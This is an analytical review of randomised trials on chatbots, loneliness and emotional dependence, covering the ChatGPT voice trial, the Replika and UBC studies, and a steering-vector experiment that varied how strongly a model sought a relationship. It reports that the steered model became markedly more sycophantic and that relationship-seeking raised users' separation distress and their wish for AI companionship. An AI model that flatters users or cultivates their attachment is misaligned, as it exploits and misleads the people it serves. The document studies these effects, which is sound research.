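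The method assumes that people tend to comply with the message rather than defy it. It also assumes that the message does not change their true response. This second assumption is especially hard to meet in studies of loneliness, because telling someone that a conversation should comfort them may actually comfort them. The bounds would then include some expectation effect as well as demand, and would be wider than demand alone warrants.

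### Whether small demand effects carry over to loneliness

De Quidt and colleagues tried the method on 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money or taking a risk, with about 19,000 people online. With messages like those in the table, the gap averaged only 0.13 standard deviations. It was about 0.6 when people were told "You will do us a favor" if they answered a certain way, so participants do respond to a blunt enough request.

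Other teams have found similarly weak responses. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political experiments with more than 12,000 people and found that telling participants the hypothesis did not change the average results. Woodley and colleagues tested 2,252 people on sharing money, judging a moral dilemma and rating a social group. In the money task, 57% of people told to expect generosity believed this was the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those told nothing. The first group gave away 35 cents of a dollar and the second gave away 32, a difference within chance. Across the three tasks, demand effects were probably smaller than 0.20. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough.

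None of these experiments measured loneliness, where there is reason to expect larger distortions. Claiming to feel less lonely, unlike giving away money, requires no sacrifice. People may also find it hard to say whether their loneliness is 30 or 40, so a hint could change their answer. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* cites a meta-analysis of 250 attempts to change people's mood, in which the effects were weaker when researchers controlled for demand. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* reports that revealing a hypothesis had an average effect of 0.21 across 52 studies, but the effect in a new study could plausibly fall between −0.46 and 0.89.

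In Woodley and colleagues' third task, the one most like a loneliness experiment, people rated a social group before and after an intervention meant to change their attitude. Telling participants the expected result shifted the change in ratings by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This is mildly reassuring, since participants can easily adjust these ratings, as they can ratings of loneliness. But a loneliness experiment with a caring chatbot may already make its purpose obvious. Telling participants the hypothesis would then change their answers little, and researchers could wrongly conclude that there was no demand effect. With the bounding method, researchers avoid this mistake by also telling some participants to expect the opposite result.

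Demand effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations would explain less than half of the companion's advantage over the limited chatbot (0.50), but could explain all of the general assistant's advantage (0.15). The companion therefore probably relieves loneliness for a short time, while the evidence that the general assistant does so is weak.

### From minutes to months

Short-lived relief does little to lower a person's average loneliness over a day unless it recurs. Suppose a session lowers loneliness by 6 points for an hour. Averaged over 16 waking hours, the reduction is 6 / 16, or about 0.4 points. *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, a PsyPost article, describes a two-week trial in which students felt better right after their chats but did not become less lonely overall.

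Brief relief could still contribute to dependence, because people tend to return to whatever eased their distress. But they also return to friends, music and exercise, so relief alone does not identify a harmful product. A company that measured only how people felt after the chat would have rated the two chatbots in the Guangzhou study equally good and missed the difference in how much people expected to need each one.

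Those answers about future need may be an early sign of dependence, or the feeling behind them may fade by the next day. Researchers could test this by asking people the same questions after their first session with a companion, then tracking for several months whether high scorers use it more, struggle to stop, or turn to friends less often. If the scores predicted these outcomes, companies could screen many designs with short experiments and reserve long trials for the most worrying ones.

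## Trials that assign people a chatbot for weeks

Researchers have assigned people a chatbot for several weeks to find out whether daily conversations make them less lonely over time, whether any short-term relief fades with the novelty, and whether some people come to need the chatbot. The largest trial described here compared versions of ChatGPT with one another. Two smaller trials compared a companion chatbot with word games, a short journal or another person.

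### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI jointly ran the 28-day ChatGPT trial mentioned earlier. Fang and colleagues describe it in full, and Phang and colleagues report it alongside their study of usage logs. The team recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial and earned $100 each. Participants received a ChatGPT account for the study and had to use it for at least five minutes a day.

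Participants were randomly assigned to one of three versions of ChatGPT. One used text only, one had a neutral voice and was instructed to be professional and emotionally distant, and one had a more engaging voice than ChatGPT's usual one. Participants were also randomly assigned a type of conversation. Some received a personal topic each day, such as a treasured memory, some received a practical one, such as saving money, and the rest chose their own topics. This made nine conditions, with an average of 109 people in each.

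The team measured four outcomes. They scored loneliness from 1 to 4 and socialisation, meaning contact with family and friends, from 0 to 5. They measured emotional dependence with the ADS-9 questionnaire and problematic use with the PCUS, both described earlier and scored from 1 to 5.

Participants answered the questions on loneliness and socialisation before they began, but first answered those on dependence and problematic use at the end of week one. The trial therefore has no baseline for the two outcomes most specific to chatbots. If the engaging voice raised dependence from 1.2 to 1.6 in the first week and it then stayed at 1.6, the measured change from week one to week four would be zero. Comparing final scores between the arms could still reveal the effect, unless researchers first subtracted the week-one scores.

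By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less than at the start. Every arm used ChatGPT, so the results cannot show whether it caused either change. In the one-week companion study in the previous section, people who only answered questions also became less lonely.

Phang and colleagues ran their emotion classifiers on the trial's 31,857 conversations. The engaging voice showed more emotional behaviour than the neutral one, as intended. Unexpectedly, the text version showed more than either voice, so comparing text with the engaging voice does not compare a cold chatbot with a warm one.

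### Two accounts of the results

The team has given two different accounts of what the assigned versions did. According to the first, published in March 2025, people who used either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people who used text, once the analysis controlled for how long they used ChatGPT. But people who spent a long time with the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than comparable text users. People who had personal conversations were lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but less dependent and less prone to problematic use.

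The revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. It therefore does not support the conclusion that giving a chatbot a voice protects users, which a company might have drawn from the earlier version.

A weakness of the first account is that it controls for how long people used ChatGPT, even though the version they were assigned affected that time. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice.

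### How controlling for use can create a false effect

Suppose half the people in each arm are having an ordinary month and half are having a bad one. A bad month makes people more dependent and more talkative. The voice makes everyone talk two minutes longer but has no effect on dependence.

| Arm and month | Minutes a day | Dependence score |
|---|---|---|
| Text, ordinary month | 4 | 1 |
| Text, bad month | 6 | 3 |
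| Voice, ordinary month | 6 | 1 |
| Voice, bad month | 8 | 3 |

The average dependence score is 2 in both arms, which correctly shows that the voice had no effect. If we control for use by comparing only people who talk for six minutes a day, the text user scores 3 and the voice user scores 1, so the voice appears to reduce dependence by two points. This happens because only people having a bad month reach six minutes by text, while people having an ordinary month reach it by voice. Matching people on minutes therefore removes the balance between the arms that randomisation had created.

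Statistical models that control for use do the same thing with averages. For two arms and a straight-line adjustment:

adjusted difference = raw difference − slope × extra minutes

The slope is how much the outcome rises with each additional minute among people in the same arm. In the example, the adjusted difference is 0 − 1 × 2 = −2. The slope is also misleading, because it makes it look as if each minute adds a point of dependence when the bad month caused the whole increase.

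In the real trial, people assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for 1.81 minutes a day more than those assigned text, and heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and more prone to problematic use. Controlling for use would therefore make the engaging voice look beneficial on all three outcomes even if it had no effect on them. The March account reported benefits on the same three outcomes.

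Daily use is a post-treatment variable, meaning that it is measured after the treatment begins and the treatment may have changed it. Controlling for age, gender or loneliness measured before the trial is safe, since the voice could not have altered them. Controlling for the week-one dependence score is less safe, because participants had already used their assigned version for a week when they gave it. The March account also reported that people with high "initial" dependence improved more with the engaging voice than with text, but it measured initial dependence with that same week-one score.

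A researcher may want the adjusted figure to learn whether a voice would affect people differently from text if both groups talked for the same time. To answer that, the researcher would have to measure everything that influences both use and dependence, including the bad month. A minute of use would also have to be comparable in each arm, which is doubtful because, as Phang and colleagues note, people can type several questions at once but tend to ask them aloud one at a time. A company deciding whether to launch an engaging voice needs the unadjusted difference, since the extra minutes are part of the voice's effect on users.

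The revised abstract does not explain why the results changed, and the control for daily use may not be the whole reason. The March text already contained analyses with conflicting results. In one model that controlled for daily use, voice had significant effects. In another that also controlled for daily use but accounted for repeated answers from the same people, no condition had a significant effect. In a third, with more controls, the engaging voice was still associated with lower dependence and less problematic use.

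The first of these models seems to have treated each person's five weekly records as five separate people. It has 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of observations it treats as independent, and 981 people with five records each would give 4,905. Counting people several times can make chance differences look significant. If each person's weekly scores correlated at 0.8, the correct standard error for a difference between arms would be about twice the one from such a model (√(1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 2).

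The revised account is safer to rely on because the March findings depended so heavily on the choice of model. It does not prove that the versions were equally harmless, because the trial is good evidence against a large average difference between them but only weak evidence against a small one. With about 327 people using each version, a simple comparison of two versions has a margin of error of about ±0.15 standard deviations, which for emotional dependence is about 0.11 points on the five-point scale.

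### Why heavier use was not a randomised treatment

Both accounts show most clearly that people who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten equal groups by total time using it. Most people aimed for roughly the required 140 minutes over the 28 days, while a few went far beyond it. Among the heaviest users, socialisation fell significantly, and dependence and problematic use rose significantly.

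Participants chose whether to keep talking after the first five minutes, so randomisation does not protect this comparison from bias. A break-up during the month could have increased someone's use and reduced their contact with friends. People who come to need ChatGPT will also tend to use it more, so heavy use would be correlated with dependence even if the extra minutes did no harm.

Because participants were assigned to conditions at random, the number of people who became heavy users can be compared fairly across conditions. Among the tenth of participants who spent the most time with the chatbot, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. This suggests a company can influence how many heavy users it has, but it doesn't show whether heavy use harms them.

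The trial also provides a little randomised evidence about time itself, because people randomly assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for 1.81 more minutes a day than people assigned text. If the voice affected dependence only by adding minutes, an instrumental variable analysis could estimate the effect of one extra minute a day by dividing the difference in dependence between the two arms by 1.81. Even if the arms had ended with identical scores, the margin of 0.15 standard deviations would become about 0.08 per minute, or 0.8 for an extra ten minutes a day. That range includes both serious harm and great benefit, so the trial cannot settle whether heavy use is harmful. It is also hard to believe that the voice affects dependence only through time, since it may affect people in other ways.

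### Replika against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group without a chatbot, unlike the ChatGPT trial. The study randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots from the start and end of each session as proof. Both groups did their assigned activity an average of 6.6 days a week, so people ignoring their instructions cannot explain the results.

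The analysis covered the 155 people who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which covered friendships, support and belonging. They also gave similar ratings of how the activity had affected their dealings with other people. With groups this small, the margin of error is about 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a lasting benefit of 0.20, the average relief after a session in the one-week companion study.

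Replika users did differ from the players on one measure, agreeing more strongly that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now". On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.95 on day 7, compared with 1.46 for the players. The gap was similar on day 14 but not statistically significant on day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people, but the questions did not say whether the company should be human, so someone who wanted to talk to Replika could have given the same answers.

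Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked people whether they had continued. Of the 65 who replied in each group, 40 (62%) had kept playing the word games and 14 (22%) had kept using Replika, though only six still used it by then. This is good evidence that three weeks of assigned use does not create a lasting habit in most people. It is weaker evidence about dependence, because someone can play Wordle every morning without minding a missed day, and any of the six remaining Replika users might have been distressed to lose it.

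### What mediation assumes

Guingrich and Graziano argue that the lack of an overall effect hides a more complicated pattern. People who began with a stronger desire for company tended to anthropomorphise Replika more, meaning that they attributed feelings, consciousness and other human qualities to it. Those who did so also reported that Replika had a greater impact on their social lives. The researchers tested this sequence with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things passes through a third:

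indirect link = 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.16

total link = 0.16 + 0.13 = 0.29

The 0.54 is the link from desire for company to anthropomorphism, and the 0.30 is the link from anthropomorphism to reported impact. The 0.13 is the part of the link from desire for company to reported impact that does not pass through anthropomorphism, so slightly over half of the total link passes through it.

These numbers can be interpreted as causal effects only under strong assumptions. No unmeasured factor can affect more than one of the three variables, and the events must happen in the assumed order. Multiplying the two links also assumes that anthropomorphism has the same effect on people however much they want company. Mediation analysis deliberately controls for a variable that arises between the cause and the outcome, so it has the same weakness as the adjustment for daily use in the ChatGPT trial.

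Randomisation does not protect this analysis from confounding, because the analysis includes only Replika users and starts from their desire for company, which was not randomly assigned. Starting from the random assignment to Replika would have protected the first link but not the second, because a trial can't randomly assign people to see Replika as human.

The second link is open to doubt because people rated Replika's human qualities and its impact on them in the same surveys, so either opinion could have shaped the other. An enthusiastic person might also give high ratings to everything. The word-game group provides a check, since its members answered the same questions about the games. Those who attributed more human qualities to the games also reported a greater impact, and the link was 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. Seeing Wordle as conscious is unlikely to change a person's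 friendships, so some of the link for Replika probably reflects how people use rating scales.

For the mediation analysis, the researchers measured "impact" as how far each rating was from neutral, whether the person called the effect helpful or harmful. In a separate analysis, people who anthropomorphised Replika more tended to call its effect more helpful, but they showed no significant difference on the fuller social health questionnaire. The results are therefore better evidence about who believes Replika helps them than about whom it changes. To test the proposed mechanism directly, researchers could randomly assign people to a more or less human-seeming version of the same companion.

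### A supportive chatbot against a fellow student

A companion that does no better than word games might still be a reasonable substitute for people who lack human company. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested this in the two-week student trial from the previous section. As described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left their old friends and not yet made new ones. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day about what they had done.

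The researchers tried to give the chatbot, Sam, every advantage. Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that they based it on research into what makes a good friend. Sam remembered earlier conversations, used emojis, asked follow-up questions and responded warmly to good news as well as bad. Students talked to it on Discord, an app many already used, and the student pairs also texted there.

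Only the students who texted a peer became significantly less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% in both the Sam and journal groups. These percentages are hard to compare with results from other trials because converting them into standardised effects requires the students' average starting score and the standard deviation.

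Students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but they did not become less lonely over the two weeks.

After the two weeks, the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week. A third of the student pairs continued, compared with 14% of the students assigned to Sam and 3% of those assigned to keep a journal. As with Replika, most people stopped once they no longer had to take part. The comparison slightly favors the pairs, since a student who has lost interest may still reply when the other student writes.

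The researchers suggest that Sam failed because students had no chance to give support in return. They used a language model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations and found that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. The explanation is plausible, but as in the Replika mediation analysis, nobody randomly assigned students to give more or less support. Researchers could test it by having one version of Sam describe troubles of its own and ask for advice. If the explanation is right, that version should reduce loneliness more, though it might also make students more dependent on Sam.

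There are simpler explanations. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the paired students met briefly in person before they began texting. A fellow student can also suggest lunch or bring someone to a party, and about a third of the pairs exchanged contact details. The trial therefore compared Sam with a new acquaintance on the same campus, who could offer much more than messages. To isolate the difference between human and AI conversation, researchers could pair students with strangers in another country whom they would never meet.

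Petrova adds that most of the students were not very lonely at the start, which left little room for improvement. The peers still lowered loneliness, so this cannot fully explain why Sam did not. The study did not test whether a chatbot would help severely isolated people, but Dunn suggests it might.

### How the comparison group changes the question

The students who talked to Sam are the same in both comparisons, but their 2% looks like no benefit next to the journal and a clear disadvantage next to the peer. If the trial had included only Sam, the 2% might have looked like a small improvement. None of these interpretations is wrong, because they are answers to different questions.

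In the five-week experiment mentioned at the start, Chandra and colleagues (2025) assigned 89 people to talk to ChatGPT or a similar chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, while a comparison group of 60 went on using the internet and AI as usual. According to Guingrich and Graziano, the people assigned to talk to a chatbot became more attached to it but not more dependent on it.

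| Trial | Comparison group | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Another version of ChatGPT | Does the version matter to people who all use ChatGPT? |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Is ten minutes with Replika better or worse than ten minutes of another light activity? |
| UBC | One-sentence journal | Does talking to Sam add anything to a brief daily reflection? |
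| UBC | Texting a fellow student | Does Sam help new students as much as a new acquaintance does? |
| Chandra and colleagues | Internet and AI as usual | What happens when people add regular emotional conversations with AI to their lives? |

Each comparison rules out only some alternative explanations. Word games take about as long as a chat with Replika, and both groups had reminders, surveys and interviews with a researcher, so screen time or the attention participants received would be unlikely to explain a difference between them. But players had less reason than Replika users to expect social benefits, so a demand effect could have favoured Replika. The games may also be partly social, since many people send their Wordle scores to friends.

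The journal controls for the daily routine and for thinking about one's day, but it takes far less time than exchanging eight or ten messages. If an hour with Sam replaced an hour with a roommate, this comparison would include that loss in Sam's effect, which is appropriate for measuring how the chatbot affects a person's life. In the word-game trial, both activities took time away from something else, so any harm from lost time with friends would largely cancel out.

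Comparing people assigned a chatbot with people asked to live as usual comes closest to testing what happens when someone downloads a companion. The large French experiment described at the start used this comparison. The comparison measures the whole effect of the added conversations, including the time they take, but it cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of a new routine or of expecting to feel better.

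Dependence is harder to compare across groups than loneliness. Asking Wordle players how distressed they would be to lose Replika makes no sense, and they would get the lowest possible score. Almost any dependence among Replika users would then look like an effect of Replika, simply because the Wordle players had no Replika to lose. It is more useful to compare chatbots that differ in design, or to compare Replika with other things people can come to need, using questions that suit both.

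For loneliness, the best comparison is usually whatever the person would realistically have instead of the chatbot. A university can easily pair new students with each other, so the peer group is the right standard for deciding whether to give them a chatbot. For an 85-year-old who rarely leaves home, a trial should compare the chatbot with a volunteer's weekly phone call if one is available, and with life as usual otherwise.

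## A trial that varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship

The versions compared in the ChatGPT trial differed in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what any one feature did. Kirk and colleagues tried to vary only relationship-seeking, in measured amounts, by altering the model's internal calculations.

### Steering vectors

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers that recalculate them. The last layer produces the probabilities for the next word. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

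new activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the vector and λ (lambda) is the dose. A positive dose pushes the model towards the trait, a negative dose pushes it away, and a zero dose has no effect. The method requires access to a model's internals, so the team used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download.

To find the right vector, the team first had three language models write 5,510 test cases. A typical case has a user asking for emotional support and two possible replies, one that seeks a relationship and one that avoids it. The team then discarded the weakest cases and split longer conversations at each turn. This produced 16,141 examples, and the team held back 245 for testing.

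Training then adjusted v to make this quantity as small as possible across the examples:

loss = −log σ(d × β × (gain of seeking reply − gain of avoiding reply))

The gain is the logarithm of the factor by which a reply's probability changes when the researchers add d × v to the activations. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is set at 0.1. Suppose d is 1, and adding v doubles the probability of the seeking reply and halves that of the avoiding reply. The gains are 0.69 and −0.69, so the loss is −log σ(0.139), or about 0.63. A vector with no effect would give a loss of 0.69. In training, d switches at random between 1 and −1, so the same vector comes to make the model warmer when added and colder when subtracted.

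The team tried nine layers and chose the 31st, where the vector gave strong control over relationship-seeking with little loss of coherence.

### Checking the vector

Before the main trial, 297 people rated conversations at doses from −1.5 to 1.5. Some conversations were written in advance, and others were live chats at a randomly chosen dose. Six of the ratings concerned relationship-seeking, such as whether the chatbot was cold or warm, or more like a tool or a friend. Others concerned coherence. Higher doses made the chatbot seem more relationship-seeking, but quality appeared to fall at the extremes, so the trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

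The trial steered the model with a vector instead of a prompt telling it how friendly to be. A prompt is only text at the start of a conversation, and later text can override it, so a participant who typed "act more like a tool" might undo their assigned condition. The vector is harder to undo because the program adds it again whenever the model processes text. In simulated conversations, requests for a less friendly style lowered the relationship-seeking scores of prompted models by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's scores changed by less than 0.25 points.

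That test used doses of ±1.5, stronger than any in the trial. The unsteered model shifted by 4.2 points, about as much as the prompted models. Participants may therefore have somewhat influenced the chatbot at the milder doses, including 0.5, where several of the trial's effects peaked.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. People may have become attached to the chatbot partly because it agreed with them. Researchers could investigate this by training a second vector for sycophancy and using it to keep sycophancy constant while they vary relationship-seeking.

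### A month of conversations and a single session

The main study began with 2,028 British adults, who talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday for four weeks. Chance determined three things for each person:

- the dose of relationship-seeking
- whether they discussed their emotional and personal lives or British politics, where the chatbot argued for one side
- whether the chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations

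This makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each. A comparison of emotional with political topics can use all 20 combinations, ten on each side, which gives about 1,000 people per side.

Every Friday, participants rated statements about their attachment to the chatbot from 0 to 100. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 (91%) finished the trial, and dropout was similar in every arm. Dropout is therefore much less of a concern than in the ChatGPT trial, which lost more than half of its recruits.

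A separate study gave 1,506 people a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, with the same three random assignments. About a month later, 1,303 of them answered further questions, with no more study conversations in between. Researchers can use this group to see which effects appear only after repeated exposure.

### Fading appeal, growing attachment

At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions (doses of 0.5 and 1) more likeable and engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1). This difference shrank over the month as the seeking versions became less appealing and the avoiding ones became more appealing.

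Mood followed a similar course. Averaged over the month, people's mood was 2.53 points higher on a 100-point scale after talking to a seeking version than after talking to an avoiding one. But the mood benefit fell by 0.12 points per session with the seeking versions and by 0.04 with the avoiding ones. At those rates, the gap would narrow from about 3.3 points to 1.8 over 20 sessions.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Separation distress was 6.04 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew over the month. At the end, people who had used those versions also rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46), controlling for the answer each person gave before the trial.

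The topic of conversation mattered at least as much as the chatbot's manner. Discussing emotional matters instead of politics raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.50 points. So even if a company made its chatbot less affectionate, users who mostly talk to it about their troubles could still come to want its companionship.

After a single session, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on intentions a month later, as the difference of 1.29 points was well within the range expected by chance. Repeated conversations are a likely reason for the larger effect in the main study, but the timing of the questions also differed. The month-long group answered just after their last conversation, when the chatbot was fresh in their minds, while the single-session group had not used it for weeks.

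The relationship-seeking versions also moved participants' view of their chatbot 14.48 points toward friend on a scale from tool to friend, although on average participants still placed it nearer to tool. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, even though participants clearly noticed it. They rated the chatbot's recall at 83.6 out of 100 with summaries and 33.0 without.

### Dose-response curves

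A dose-response curve plots an outcome against the amount of a treatment, which here was how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. Attachment, seeing the chatbot as friend-like and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that gushing emotion and claims of lived experience from a machine put people off.

To draw the curves, the team fitted an equation with up to three powers of the dose:

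outcome = a + b × λ + c × λ² + d × λ³

With b alone, the line can only rise or fall steadily. The squared term lets it bend once, and the cubed term lets it bend twice, so it can fall, rise and fall again. This curve has four adjustable numbers and is fitted to only five doses, so it will pass close to almost any set of five averages. The pre-registered analysis simply compared the two positive doses with the two negative ones. The team prioritized the curves after seeing how uneven the effects were, but they report that the main findings also hold in the simpler analysis.

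Where the effect peaks is less certain than whether there is an effect. The trial tested no values between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the peak could lie in either gap.

The peak matters because many chatbots may already be near it. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that recent ones behaved, on average, like the trial's model at a dose of about 0.3. Scores had been rising by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. If the curve applies to commercial chatbots, lowering an effusive companion's dose from 1 to 0.5 could strengthen users' attachment. A rule that only required companies to reduce affectionate language might then backfire.

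### The goodbye task

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down. Participants could say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time but didn't increase their pay, which was fixed.

Overall, 44% chose to say goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left without saying goodbye, so the choice seems to reflect attachment. But people also say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, so 44% is not an estimate of how many were dependent.

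Goodbye rates varied with the dose, but the average difference between the seeking and avoiding versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.387). Rates were highest at 0.5 but were also raised at −1, the coldest setting. An average can hide this pattern, as some hypothetical rates show.

| Dose | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said goodbye (invented) | 47% | 39% | 42% | 50% | 38% |

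The two avoiding doses average 43% and the two seeking doses average 44%, so the contrast is almost zero, even though the rate drops 12 points between doses 0.5 and 1. The contrast is still the right test of whether seeking versions produce more goodbyes overall, which is the question the team had registered. The curve gives some evidence that a moderately warm chatbot produces more goodbyes, but the high rate at −1 is hard to explain by attachment. Perhaps some people wanted to see whether a cold chatbot would soften at the end. If so, some were disappointed, since 15.8% of those who said goodbye at that dose felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

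Kirk and colleagues also report that people were "twice as likely" to say goodbye after a month as after one session, but this figure is an odds ratio of 2.02. The probability of saying goodbye was about 1.6 times as high after a month. Odds are the number who said goodbye divided by the number who did not, so the 44% who said goodbye after a month gives odds of 0.44 / 0.56, or 0.79. Half of that is 0.39, which corresponds to about 28% after one session.

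### Emotional and social health

The team combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. After a month, users of the seeking and avoiding versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Given these narrow intervals, a warmer manner probably improved either score by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation, if at all.

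People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). Either the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good, and the month-long study couldn't show which because everyone in it used a chatbot. The team therefore compared both groups with the single-session group. People who had talked about politics for a month were 0.09 standard deviations better off than that group, while those who had talked about their feelings were about the same (0.01). Kirk and colleagues conclude that emotional conversations may take up time that people could have spent on something more beneficial.

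The interval printed for the political result, 0.08 to 0.25, is inconsistent with the estimate of 0.09, because regressions of this kind put the estimate in the middle of the interval, which here is 0.165. An interval centered on 0.09 and as wide as the one for emotional conversations would run from about 0.03 to 0.15. At least one of the printed numbers is presumably a misprint, so the size of the benefit is unclear, though its direction is still clear.

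A more serious problem is that participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Both studies recruited from the same online panel, but people willing to commit to 20 sessions may differ from those who sign up for one in ways that adjusting for their starting scores does not remove. The table separates comparisons between randomly assigned groups from the others.

| Comparison | Outcome | Result | Randomised? |
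|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking against avoiding versions | Separation distress | +6.04 points | Yes |
| Seeking against avoiding versions | Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 points | Yes |
| Emotional against political topics | Intention to seek AI companionship | +7.50 points | Yes |
| Emotional against political topics | Emotional health | −0.06 standard deviations | Yes |
| A month against one session | Saying goodbye | Odds 2.02 times as high | No |
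| A month against one session, political topics | Emotional health | +0.09 standard deviations | No |
| More against less distressed participants | Intention to seek AI companionship | Higher among the more distressed | No |

The chatbot's appeal faded faster in the relationship-seeking versions than in the relationship-avoiding ones. Because this finding compares trends between randomised arms, the difference can be attributed to the chatbot's version. A rise within one arm could also come from the season or from participants knowing that the study was about to end.

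### Rebuilding the "number needed to harm"

Kirk and colleagues treat falling enjoyment combined with rising separation distress as a sign of dependence. They fitted a line to each person's ratings and sorted people by whether the lines rose or fell.

| | Distress rose | Distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Enjoyment fell | 23.0% (dependency profile) | 18.1% |

Some people will show the dependency profile by chance. In this trial, enjoyment fell for about 41% of people and distress rose for about 68%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% (0.41 × 0.68) would show the profile. The actual figure is lower because enjoyment and distress tended to rise or fall together.

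The team expressed the difference between the arms as a number needed to harm, a measure from medicine that gives how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk in exposed group − risk in comparison group)

They report a figure of 23 for seeking against avoiding versions and an odds ratio of 1.28, which together imply that about 25.2% of people showed the profile with seeking versions and 20.8% with avoiding ones, since 1 / (0.252 − 0.208) is about 23. Among 1,000 users of each version, that would be 252 people against 208. Most people with the profile would have shown it with either version.

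The estimate is also imprecise. If the 1,820 people who finished were spread evenly across the doses, each group had about 728 members, and the 95% interval for the 4.4-point difference runs from roughly zero to 8.7 points. The number needed to harm could therefore be as low as 12, or so high that the difference hardly matters. The team used a one-sided test for an increase and reported a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual threshold. One-sided tests are reasonable when researchers commit to a direction beforehand, but Kirk and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

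The evidence is stronger for people who had both a seeking version and emotional conversations, compared with people who had neither. The number needed to harm falls to 11, and the p-value would be about 0.004 even in a two-sided test. The implied risks are about 27% with both and 18% with neither. This 9-point gap is close to the sum of the separate gaps for manner and topic, about 4.4 points each, so there is no sign that combining the two adds risk beyond their separate effects.

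The definition of harm is open to several objections. It uses only the direction of each person's trend line, so someone whose enjoyment slips by half a point counts the same as someone who comes to dislike the chatbot. The distress line is based on four weekly answers to a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". To reduce the noise in such lines, the statistical model pulls each person's slope towards the average, so someone with erratic answers may count as increasingly distressed mainly because most other people were. Such errors occur in every arm and usually make differences between arms look smaller, so they probably did not create the result.

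Distress also rose in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good. Someone who answered 30 for three weeks and then 40 in the fourth would have a fitted slope of 3 points a week. That person may have been sad about the farewell without needing the chatbot more each week.

The enjoyment half of the profile has a different weakness. Relationship-seeking versions started out more appealing, so enjoyment of them had more room to fall. Suppose one person's enjoyment drops from 85 to 75 with a warm chatbot, another's rises from 50 to 60 with a cold one, and both become slightly sadder at parting. Only the first person fits the dependency profile, even though they still like their chatbot more. Part of the difference between the arms may therefore be fading novelty that has already been counted once.

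These weaknesses limit how strongly the findings can be stated. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, presents them as addiction-like patterns in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. The randomised comparisons support the milder conclusion that relationship-seeking made people somewhat sadder to stop and more inclined to seek such company again, while the extra appeal of relationship-seeking wore off. Kirk and colleagues point out that severe addiction involves continuing despite harm, which they did not find in their general sample. They suggest that the greater risk may be that chatbots crowd out better uses of time.

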